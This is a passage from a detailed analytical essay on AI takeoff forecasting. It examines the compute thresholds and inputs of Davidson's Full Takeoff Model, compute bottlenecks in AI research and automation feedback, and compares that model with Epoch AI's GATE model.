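The alternative handles the second story better, because a trick that helps with hard tasks gives no reason to think that easy ones will take more compute. It is less convincing for the first story, because adding 3 OOMs to top raises the 50% threshold nearly a thousandfold, from 5.2e33 to 5.1e36, whereas the original formula raises it only to 1e35. Almost all the extra difficulty therefore falls between 20% and 50% automation, and the last half of the tasks still spans about 2.3 OOMs. If the forecaster thinks only the hardest tasks need huge reinforcement-learning runs, neither curve represents her view well. Some of the increase from 8.6 to 11 years probably comes from this change to the middle of the curve rather than from removing the early wake-up.

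The critic doesn't claim that the new curve is right, and grants that it has the opposite fault, since it leaves the early thresholds unchanged even when all tasks should move closer together. But the comparison shows that the choice of shape can change the model's dates by years. Separate inputs for the spread below 20% and for the hardest few percent of tasks would let users state their beliefs about each directly.

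### New tasks

Automating everything on the fixed list of 2020 tasks isn't full automation if people have moved into new work that AI can't do. Davidson suggests that users who expect many new tasks can include them in the requirement for full automation and change a setting so that automated tasks become less important to output.

The critic objects that top would then depend on the date. If full automation is five years away, few new tasks will have appeared and the list hardly changes. If it is forty years away, a forecaster has to guess what work people will be doing by then. That work depends partly on how AI develops, which the model is supposed to predict. The objection is strongest when training requirements are high, because the economy then has the most time to change.

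### The compute needed to run the AI

Automating a task also requires enough compute to run the AI, so the model has a second curve for running compute. It uses the same formula with a different top and gap. At its top, an AI that can do every cognitive task needs about 1.7e16 FLOP/s per copy, a more exact version of the 1e16 that Davidson usually quotes.

One possible version of the second curve assumes that training compute rises with the square of model size, as under Chinchilla's rule, while running compute rises in proportion to model size. A 10,000-fold gap in training compute would then mean a 100-fold gap in running compute, and AI that can do 20% of tasks would need about 1.7e14 FLOP/s per copy.

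The *Takeoff speeds report* explains how much running compute is enough to automate a task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to write more than a billion equally useful ones before it can replace everyone at that task. The requirement may also grow as automation proceeds. If AI takes over emails and people spend the freed time programming, replacing everyone who programs then takes more copies of the AI.

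Davidson finds that running compute is rarely the bottleneck, because training a capable model takes far more computation than running one copy for a work year. A person who works 8 hours a day for 250 days works for 7.2 million seconds. Running a copy at 1.7e16 FLOP/s for that long takes 1.2e23 FLOP, about 13 orders of magnitude less than the 1e36 FLOP needed to train it.

The same holds at 20% automation. A training run of 1e32 FLOP over four months uses about 1e25 FLOP/s. At 1.7e14 FLOP/s per copy, the same hardware could run 60 billion copies. Even if each copy needed as much compute as one that can do everything, it could run about 600 million. The training run would also probably have used only a small part of the world's chips.

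Running compute can still hold back automation if training requirements are low.

### How many tasks a training cluster could serve

A smaller example shows the limit at a scale closer to recent models. It assumes a training run of 3e25 physical FLOP and the formula

training FLOP = 3 × h × k × m × p²

where

- p is the number of parameters;
- k is the FLOP per parameter for each token the model processes, set at 1.5;
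- m is the number of training tokens per parameter, set at 20 to follow Chinchilla;
- h is an allowance for longer horizons, set at 1.5.

The factor of 3 is needed because training adds a backward pass to each forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much compute.

1. p = √(3e25 ÷ (3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 20)) ≈ 4.7e11 parameters.
2. Each token costs 1.5 × 4.7e11 ≈ 7.1e11 FLOP to produce.
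3. If training lasted 1e7 seconds, the hardware performs 3e25 ÷ 1e7 = 3e18 FLOP/s.
4. It can therefore produce 3e18 ÷ 7.1e11 ≈ 4.2 million tokens a second.
5. At 10 tokens a second per task, it can work on about 420,000 tasks at once.

Running day and night, these copies would work as many hours as about 1.8 million people on 40-hour weeks. That would be enough labor to transform a particular industry, but far too little to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. If a model of this size could perform 20% of tasks, a shortage of chips would delay automation for some time.

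Other chips would help. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites an estimate that all the world's discrete graphics processors could perform about 2e28 FLOP in a year, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They could run about 90 million such tasks at once if nobody used them for anything else.

Larger training runs increase the number of tasks more slowly than might be expected.

| Training run (physical FLOP) | Parallel tasks at 10 tokens a second |
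|---|---|
| 3e25 | 420,000 |
| 3e27 | 4.2 million |
| 3e29 | 42 million |
| 3e33 | 4.2 billion |

A training run with 100 times as much compute uses 100 times as much hardware, but it produces a model with ten times as many parameters, which needs ten times as much compute per token. The number of tasks the hardware can perform therefore grows only with the square root of training compute. Longer horizons raise the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run it. If h were four times as large, the same training run would produce a model half the size, and the hardware could perform twice as many tasks.

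### Trading training compute for running compute

Developers can use surplus running compute to compensate for a smaller training run. In one of Davidson's examples, a model trained with a tenth of the compute required for AGI makes up for this with 100 times as much thinking time. In another, a model trained with a hundredth of the required compute needs 100 times as much running compute.

These examples imply different exchange rates. In the table, training AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, each AGI runs on 1e16 FLOP/s, and the training chips are then available to run the model for as long as training took. The last two columns give the output as the number of AGIs that would produce the same amount.

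| Training run | AGIs the hardware could run | Output if 10× less training needs 10× more running compute | Output if it needs 100× more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1e35 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 1e34 | 100 billion | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 1e33 | 10 billion | 10 million | 10,000 |

If the work of a billion AGIs is enough for full automation, the better exchange rate lowers the training compute required by 2 OOMs, to 1e34, and the worse one lowers it by 1.3 OOMs, to about 4.6e34. Both savings are within Davidson's range of 1 to 3 OOMs. The savings soon reach a limit because a smaller training run uses less hardware and also produces a weaker model.

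Including this trade in the Full Takeoff Model brings full automation about five years closer in the best-guess case. The trade would help much less if AGI took only 1e30 FLOP to train, because the same hardware could then run just 10 million AGIs, leaving no surplus if a billion were needed.

Epoch AI also studied this trade and notes that it works in both directions, since some techniques make a model cheaper to run but lower its performance. Developers of widely used products may prefer those techniques. The critic of the automation curve similarly argues that if firms find AI expensive to integrate, they may want only models that are cheap to run, even if slower and costlier ones could do more of the work. The trade also seems likely to work best where answers are easy to check, because producing a thousand business plans is of little use if nobody can tell which is best.

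### Lower thresholds for research

The Full Takeoff Model has a separate automation curve for research and development in AI software and hardware. The weight of each task is its share of that research, not its share of earnings in the whole economy. Davidson sets slightly lower training requirements for these tasks because he thinks they are somewhat easier for AI to automate.

Cotra's 2022 case for expecting early automation of AI development supports this for software. It fits hardware research less well, since some of that work depends on physical experiments. Davidson also expects fewer delays in putting AI to work in both fields because neither deals directly with the public, which means less regulation and less risk that customers will reject AI. These are reasons to expect faster adoption, but not a lower training requirement.

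He gives an example in which AI can automate 40% of research tasks by the time it can automate 20% of tasks in the economy. On the best-guess curve, 20% automation takes 1e32 FLOP and 40% takes about 1.4e33. The research thresholds would have to be about 14 times lower to fit the example. The table applies that reduction to the whole curve.

| Effective training compute | Share of tasks in the economy | Share of research tasks |
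|---|---|---|
| 4.9e30 | 6% | 18% |
| 1e32 | 20% | 40% |
| 5.2e33 | 50% | 75% |
| 7.2e34 | 75% | 100% |

With a difference of little more than one order of magnitude, AI would thus be able to do nearly a fifth of research tasks at wake-up, and all of them while it still could not do a quarter of the economy's tasks. These figures depend on the shape of the curve and cover only cognitive tasks. Research also needs laboratory equipment and, for software, computing power for experiments, which Davidson models separately.

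The compute needed to run AI is even less of a constraint in AI research than in the economy, because far fewer people do the work. Davidson estimates that tens of thousands of people develop software for the most advanced AI. Replacing 50,000 of them at 1.7e16 FLOP/s each would take about 8.5e20 FLOP/s, slightly less than the hardware for a 1e28 FLOP training run provides. Davidson warns that with less hardware than that, there may not be enough computing power for AGI to speed up research much.

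## How the spread of thresholds changes takeoff time

Davidson uses *takeoff* to mean the passage from 20% to 100% automation, counted from when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. If effective compute grew at a constant rate, the length of takeoff would be a simple division:

takeoff time = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs of effective compute gained each year.

The table shows this division for two growth rates. The slower one, 0.4 OOMs a year, is close to the rate Cotra expected at first. The faster one is based on more recent figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute grows at least fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year. Together these multiply effective compute by about 12 a year, or 1.1 OOMs.

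| Effective FLOP gap | Years at 0.4 OOMs a year | Years at about 1.1 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 OOMs | 5 | 1.9 |
| 4 OOMs | 10 | 3.7 |
| 8 OOMs | 20 | 7.4 |

These figures are not forecasts, because they are calculated with effective compute growing at a constant rate across the gap. In Davidson's model the rate varies, because developers can increase the size of training runs very quickly for a few years but not indefinitely, and because AI that does part of the research speeds up the rest.

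### Using more of the world's chips

Davidson's first estimate is a toy model that leaves out automation. It roughly describes how long takeoff would last if people built the AI systems but used them only for demonstrations. Four quantities grow after wake-up, the point when investors recognise AI's potential.

| What grows | Growth a year | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on computation for AI | 22% | 0.10 |
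| FLOP per dollar | 25%, rising to about 50% | 0.16 on average |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 31% | 0.13 |
| Share of the world's AI chips used for the largest run | 72%, up to a limit | 0.31 |

The hardware figure rises because it depends on cumulative research spending. In Davidson's fit to past data, each doubling of that total yields roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The total grows at about 5% a year before wake-up. Annual spending then starts growing at 17%, but the total's growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. The average in the table covers the first seven and a half years. For algorithms, each doubling of cumulative spending yields only 1.25 doublings of efficiency, but the spending grows faster, at 25% a year.

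The first three quantities together add about 0.4 OOMs a year. The fourth raises this to 0.7, but only until the largest run's share of the world's chips is near its maximum. (Davidson describes the share as tripling every year, but a continuous growth rate of 72% only doubles it, and his totals match the doubling.) In 2023 he thought the share could still rise by 3 to 4 OOMs, and he expected only 1 to 2 OOMs of that increase to remain by 2030.

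If 1 OOM of room remains when takeoff begins, the share reaches its limit after a little over three years. The next table shows the resulting takeoff times for 1 and 2 OOMs of room.

| Effective FLOP gap | Years with 1 OOM of room | Years with 2 OOMs of room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 OOMs | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| 8 OOMs | 17.5 | 15 |

Davidson rounds these to two or three years for a gap of 2 OOMs and about eight years for 4 OOMs. Doubling the gap more than doubles the time because developers cross a narrow gap while their share of the world's chips is still growing, but with a wide gap they have to wait for better chips, better algorithms and more chip factories.

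### How partial automation speeds up research

The toy model's eight years would be too long if AI did some of the research. To estimate the effect, Davidson borrowed a standard model from growth economics, in which output depends on many tasks that all have to get done. If *y* is the amount of work done on a task,

output = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ).

ρ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. When ρ is 1, the extra work makes up for the shortage completely. As ρ becomes very negative, the task with the least work done on it limits total output. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, based on evidence he considers only weakly relevant.

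Suppose AI takes over half the tasks, and each task previously got one unit of human work.

1. The people who did those tasks move to the other half, so each remaining task now gets two units.
2. If AI does two units on each of its own tasks as well, output doubles.
3. If AI does 20 units on each of its tasks, output is (0.5 × 2^−0.5 + 0.5 × 20^−0.5)^−2, or about 4.6 times the original.
4. If AI does an unlimited amount, its tasks drop out of the formula and output is (0.5 × 2^−0.5)^−2, which is 8 times the original.

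Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)^3. The exponent of 3 comes from setting ρ at −0.5. With ρ at −1.25, the exponent would be 1.8, and automating half the tasks could multiply output by at most 3.5.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest boost | Largest boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.95× |
| 40% | 1.7× | 4.6× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

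The same formula applies to the whole economy and to AI research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that when AI could automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it will speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 if it has automated 20% of research tasks, and by 1.8 if it has automated 40%. Both guesses are near the bottom of the range the formula allows. He gives a probability of about 15% to a speedup below 1.3 and 30% to one above 1.8.

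*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also models research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, and it separates two effects of better technology. Efficiency gains get more research work out of each chip, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. In Davidson's formula, if half the tasks are automated, efficiency gains alone can never raise output above eight times the original. If AI then learns half of the remaining tasks, that limit rises to 64 times the original. The feedback therefore depends heavily on how soon AI reaches the next thresholds, which depends on how far apart they are.

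In the Full Takeoff Model, AI's effect is also limited because machines and equipment do a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the limiting input is computing power for experiments instead of equipment. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so part of the speedup fades.

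With all this included, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5 in the simulations. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. It assumes that the share of research tasks left to people falls steadily from 100% to zero as effective compute crosses the gap. Crossing then takes half as long as it would without automation if progress speeds up in line with the smallest boost in the table, and a quarter as long if it speeds up in line with the largest.

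### From twelve years to three

Davidson reached his headline estimate in several steps.

| Estimate | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| Toy model, no automation | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, no automation | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of the random simulations | 3 years |

The second figure is higher than the first because the full model includes delays and bottlenecks in human investment that the toy model omits. Adding automation then cuts the takeoff time from twelve years to five.

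Finally, Epoch AI's programmers ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Each input was equally likely to fall on the slow or the fast side of Davidson's best guess. Davidson also linked some inputs. For example, high training requirements for AGI tended to come with a wide gap, and fast growth in one kind of AI investment tended to come with fast growth in the others.

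Low requirements for AGI rule out the widest gaps, so the median gap in these runs is 3.3 OOMs instead of 4. This shortens the median takeoff from five years to about four. Accounting for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortens it to three.

The table gives the full range, assuming full automation comes before 2100. The last column comes from a second set of runs, in which the median requirement for AGI is 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36.

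| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | Years from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | Economy, with a lower requirement for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 28 | 30.7 | 20 |

Takeoff lasts longer in AI research than in the wider economy because it starts earlier. By the time AI can automate 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already have automated most research tasks, so the economy's takeoff happens while research is moving fast.

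If AGI needs relatively little compute, the gap is narrower, and the largest training run will still be using only a small fraction of the world's chips when takeoff begins. Developers could then cross most of the gap just by using more of the chips that already exist, which shortens takeoff further. This is the main source of the takeoffs that last less than a year.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. In the simulations, the median doubling time for algorithmic efficiency is 2.9 years ten years before full automation, 1.2 years two years before, and 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, one year before. Someone who extrapolated from the pace of progress in the first year or two of takeoff would expect it to last much longer than it does in the model.

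Davidson adjusted the simulation results before giving his final estimates. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to allow for slow deployment and the work of gathering training data. His median stayed at three years, but his 10th percentile fell to 0.3 years and his 90th rose to 20 years.

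All these figures describe what AI could do. If AGI is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend, Davidson expects that AI will take around ten years to go from actually doing 20% of tasks to doing more than 95%. He expects workers to resist being replaced and people to hesitate to hand over important decisions.

### Which inputs matter most

To find out which inputs affect takeoff time most, Davidson moved each one from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value while holding the rest fixed. He ranks them in this order:

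1. the training requirement for AGI;
2. the effective FLOP gap;
3. how much of the benefit of extra researchers is lost because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another;
4. how much software progress a given amount of research brings;
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy;
6. how much the tasks AI can't do hold back research;
7. how far extra running compute can make up for a smaller training run.

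This ranking reflects Davidson's uncertainty about the inputs as well as how the model works. An input whose slow and fast values are far apart will rank high even if a small change to it has little effect. His range for AGI's training requirement covers many OOMs, so it isn't surprising that this input comes first.

Removing automation lengthens takeoff by seven years with best-guess inputs. Widening the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, with the 20% threshold fixed at 1e32 FLOP, lengthens takeoff from about five years to 8.6 years. In the toy model, the same three extra OOMs would add 7.5 years. Feedback from automation seems to halve the effect of a wider gap, although wake-up also comes earlier in the run with the wider gap.

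The third input can remove the acceleration altogether. If a hundred researchers get no more done than one because each step cannot start until the previous one is finished, then millions of AI researchers will not speed up progress either.

Davidson also concludes that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years unless AGI is extremely hard to build. He found it difficult to get a longer takeoff in his model if training AGI took less than 1e38 FLOP. He argues that AI is already improving quickly and should improve faster once it can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. If ten years of that faster improvement are not enough, full automation must need vastly more compute.

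The critic who examined the model's code replies that compute may not be the limit. If the later tasks need high-quality data that nobody has, investors might lose interest and takeoff could take a long time, even though AGI would take relatively little compute to train. This is a good objection, because the model has no input for data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect the supply of internet text to be too small to sustain the present pace of progress beyond 2028. Data may also be a bigger problem in some fields than in others. In maths and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. AI could then do some work well for years before it could do the rest.

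### Slower takeoff, earlier AGI

A wider gap slows takeoff, but in Davidson's model it also makes AGI arrive earlier if AGI's training requirement stays the same, because AI reaches the 20% threshold and starts speeding up research sooner. He finds that shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

A simple example gives the same ratio. Suppose the largest training run is at 1e28 effective FLOP and AGI needs 1e36. Effective compute grows by 0.4 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and then by 1 OOM a year, which is 2.5 times as fast.

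| Gap | 20% threshold | Years until 20% | Takeoff time | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 1e34 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| 4 OOMs | 1e32 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 OOMs | 1e30 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Each extra OOM in the gap moves one OOM of progress from the slow period to the fast one, where it takes one year instead of 2.5. Takeoff is therefore a year longer, but AGI comes a year and a half earlier.

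The spread of thresholds also affects long-range forecasts. Davidson became more confident of AGI by 2060 because missing that date would require both a very high training requirement and a narrow compute gap between partial and full automation, so that no earlier AI speeds up research much. He had previously worried more that the last 10% of tasks would hold everything back. He came to think that AI able to do the other 90% would attract enough investment, and speed up research enough, to reach the rest fairly soon.

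The critic objects that this result comes from changing only the gap, when whatever slows takeoff may also delay AGI. For example, if firms find it hard to fit AI into their work, the gap will be wider and AI labour will probably be a poorer substitute for human labour in research. Firms may also want only models that are cheap to run. The critic represented this by widening the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, lowering ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25, and removing the option of using more running compute in place of a larger training run. Takeoff became slower and AGI came later, although the training requirement for AGI had not changed.

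The critic is right that the result doesn't hold for every cause of a slow takeoff. The example somewhat favors this objection, though, because the option it removes brings full automation about five years closer in the best-guess case. It shows that a slow takeoff can come with later AGI, but not that it usually will. Which effect is larger depends on why takeoff is slow. If some tasks are unusually easy to automate, early automation should bring AGI forward. If laboratories struggle to use AI in research, they will benefit much less from reaching the 20% threshold early.

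Across Davidson's simulations, slower takeoff tends to go with later AGI, because the training requirement varies between runs. When AGI is hard to train, it tends to arrive late and the gap tends to be wide. Learning only that takeoff will be slow is therefore a reason to expect AGI later, although Davidson's claim is easy to misread as implying the opposite.

### How strong the feedback is

Davidson had to guess how much AI would speed up research. By 2026, laboratories had reported some figures on this. Cunningham and colleagues used them to ask whether AI could keep its own progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

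- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, over the long run;
- the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capability;
- the percentage gain in capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency.

They set the first quantity at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points, which makes the third quantity 15 ÷ ln(10), or about 6.5. The second quantity must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by at least about 15%.

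They estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9% at most. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

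A fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because the engineers reported it themselves and labour is only one part of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and newer models probably add more per point than older ones. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

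The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. In one of the paper's estimates, algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the first quantity would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, because laboratories now use so much more AI labour. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence about which side of the threshold AI research is on.

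Takeoff can be short even if the feedback stays below this threshold. At 9% a point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. In this simple model, every 1% of progress from more researchers or chips leads to another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. The feedback could therefore more than double the pace of progress as long as the other inputs keep growing. Davidson's best-guess takeoff of five years relies on growing investment as well as feedback.

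Cunningham and colleagues expect the help from AI to be uneven. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they cut that process's compute use by 90%, the total falls by 45%, and further improvements to that process can't reduce the original total by more than half. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down until AI could improve the other process too.

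They also think AI may improve rapidly at work that is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, but more slowly at the rest of the economy's work. This would be a serious problem for Davidson's model, which counts every algorithmic gain as effective compute and so as progress towards every threshold. If AI research mostly produced algorithms for coding and maths, the laboratories' effective compute for those tasks would rise quickly, but the economy would hardly get closer to the last thresholds.

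Forecasters in an August 2025 METR study thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. If the growth rate tripled from 1.1 OOMs a year, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would take about 15 months.

### Compute and time as bottlenecks

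AI researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for compute. They used 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. How strongly they responded gives the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, plenty of labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage holds back research however much labour there is.

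Their first model counts the total compute available for research and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which get more expensive every year, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

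The table shows how much these estimates differ when labour and compute have equal weight in research and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. The middle row uses an elasticity of 0.67, which corresponds to Davidson's ρ of −0.5, although he used that value for substitution between research tasks rather than between labour and compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort from 100 times the labour |
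|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35× |
| 0.67 | 3.3× |
| 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right. The first has better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the analysis changed its estimate, which shouldn't happen if the model is correct. They also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the elasticity, but if it changed much over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

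The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn from small experiments. If they need to test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones, each useful experiment will need more compute as training runs grow. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and AI might find better ways to do it.

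New algorithms may also need more training compute before they are any use. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both start at 1 and AI researchers improve the algorithms a thousandfold while compute grows only tenfold, capability rises 100-fold, not 10,000-fold. The other improvements have to wait for more chips. In Davidson's model, they would count towards crossing the gap at once.

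Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, still think the feedback could be very powerful once AI has fully automated AI research. They cite estimates that each 1% of extra research effort raises software efficiency by 1.2% to 1.9%. If that continued and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. This claim applies only after full automation of research, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the feedback in 2026 was probably too weak to sustain itself. The speedup would matter for takeoff in the wider economy if AI finished automating research while many other tasks remained to be automated.

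A large training run can last three months or more, so a laboratory could complete at most four consecutive runs in a year. In a one-year takeoff with a gap of 4 OOMs, each run would have to use ten times as much effective compute as the last. Laboratories could save time by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by finding algorithms that need shorter runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either method could help.

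## Two economic models of tasks spread by compute: GATE and Korinek and Suh

In Davidson's model, investors barely react to AI until it can readily automate 6% of tasks, and enough compute eventually automates everything on his list. Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), released in March 2025, replaces those investors with a planner who knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ask what happens to output and wages, in some of their scenarios, if no amount of compute is enough to automate every task.

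### How GATE places the thresholds

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, line up all the labour tasks in the economy from the easiest for AI to the hardest. With logarithms to base ten, the share that AI can automate is

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − log(T ÷ 10^Δ)] ÷ Δ

where

- C is effective compute, measured relative to the algorithms of 2025;
- T is the effective compute at which AI can automate every task;
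- Δ is the number of OOMs between the first new task and the last;
- f₀ is the share already automated at the start, set at 10%.

The share of tasks automated stays at f₀ below T ÷ 10^Δ and is 100% above T. Between those two points, each extra order of magnitude of compute automates an equal share of tasks.

The default for T is 1e36.5 FLOP, or about 3e36, with a range from 1e33 to 1e41. The default and range come from Cotra's distribution, which estimates the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms. *GATE* estimates that better algorithms halve compute requirements about once a year, so five years of progress should have lowered the requirement from 1e36.5 to about 1e35, but the paper doesn't adjust for this. It also applies T to both physical and cognitive work, without a separate allowance for robotics.

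Users set Δ as a fraction of the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, which the paper puts at 5e25 FLOP. By default, the distance is 10.8 OOMs and the fraction is 0.55, so Δ is about 5.9 OOMs. (One heading in the appendix gives 0.52, and one formula measures the fraction from the 20% threshold instead of from the first new task.) The table shows how the curve changes across the suggested ranges.

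| T | Fraction | Δ | First new task | Share of all tasks automated per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 0.55 | 4.0 OOMs | 1e29 | 22% |
| 1e36.5 | 0.4 | 4.3 OOMs | 1.5e32 | 21% |
| 1e36.5 | 0.55 | 5.9 OOMs | 3.6e30 | 15% |
| 1e36.5 | 0.8 | 8.6 OOMs | 7e27 | 10% |
| 1e41 | 0.55 | 8.4 OOMs | 4e32 | 11% |

The paper describes the simulated effects only in general terms. A low T or a narrow Δ makes automation rapid once AI crosses the first new threshold, while a wide Δ makes it gradual. Raising T also widens Δ, as in Davidson's estimates, but it makes the first new tasks harder, whereas Davidson's formula could make them easier.

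*GATE* acknowledges that the evidence for 0.55 is weak. Other researchers expected substantial automation within a decade, and the paper takes current trends to add 5 OOMs of compute in that time. This puts the first new task near 1e30.5. The 5 OOMs seem to leave out better algorithms, although the threshold is in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, which would add 5 OOMs in less than five years.

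### Training runs and digital workers

The C in the formula is larger than the training run itself, because developers can use extra running compute to make up for a smaller run:

C = training compute × ι^(1/m)

where ι is the increase in running compute and m sets the exchange rate. The default for m is 2, so replacing one OOM of training takes two OOMs of running compute. With ι at its maximum of 100,000, C is about 316 times the training run. A run of 1e34 FLOP could therefore, in principle, automate everything.

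The cost of doing so is another matter. The model counts AI labour in *digital workers*, each of which does as much of a task as one person. If *i* is the task's position in the line, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, a digital worker uses

(training compute the task requires ÷ actual training compute)^m × 10^(15 + 9i) FLOP a year,

where the first factor is never below 1.

The easiest tasks take 1e15 FLOP a year, a figure based on an early character-recognition program reading 20 characters a second. The hardest take 1e24 FLOP a year, or about 3e16 FLOP/s, which is nearly twice Davidson's figure for AGI. A dollar's worth of 2025 chips provides about 1e18 FLOP a year, so one digital worker doing the hardest task needs about $1 million of hardware.

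That price assumes a training run of 1e36.5 FLOP. After a run of 1e34, the same worker needs 100,000 times as much compute to run, or about $100 billion of hardware at 2025 prices. Nobody would pay that to replace one person, so the hardest tasks would stay with people until training runs grew or computation became much cheaper.

### Why 10% of tasks are automated at the start

Davidson rejected any simulation in which existing AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy. *GATE* starts with 10% of tasks automated because, at that level, its simulated economy spends about 0.1% of output on computing, which according to the paper was computing's share of world output by the 2000s.

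A share of 0.1% can mean that machines do 10% of tasks, because they do them very cheaply. Suppose a machine costs one fifty-thousandth as much as a person for the same work, a figure invented to roughly reproduce the result. In GATE, the parameter ρ is −0.65. It determines how well extra work on cheap tasks can substitute for other work.

1. Spending on an automated task, relative to a human one, is (1 ÷ 50,000)^0.394, or about 1.4%. The exponent is 0.65 ÷ 1.65.
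2. If machines do 10% of the tasks, they receive 0.1 × 1.4% ÷ 0.9, or about 0.16% of spending on tasks.
3. Labour tasks account for 65% of output, so machines receive about 0.1% of output.

The result is sensitive to both inputs. If machines were only 1,000 times cheaper than people, the same 0.1% share would imply that they did about 2% of tasks. The paper also cites an estimate that chip sales were about 0.4% of world output in 2005. Using that share with the original cost gives about 30% of tasks.

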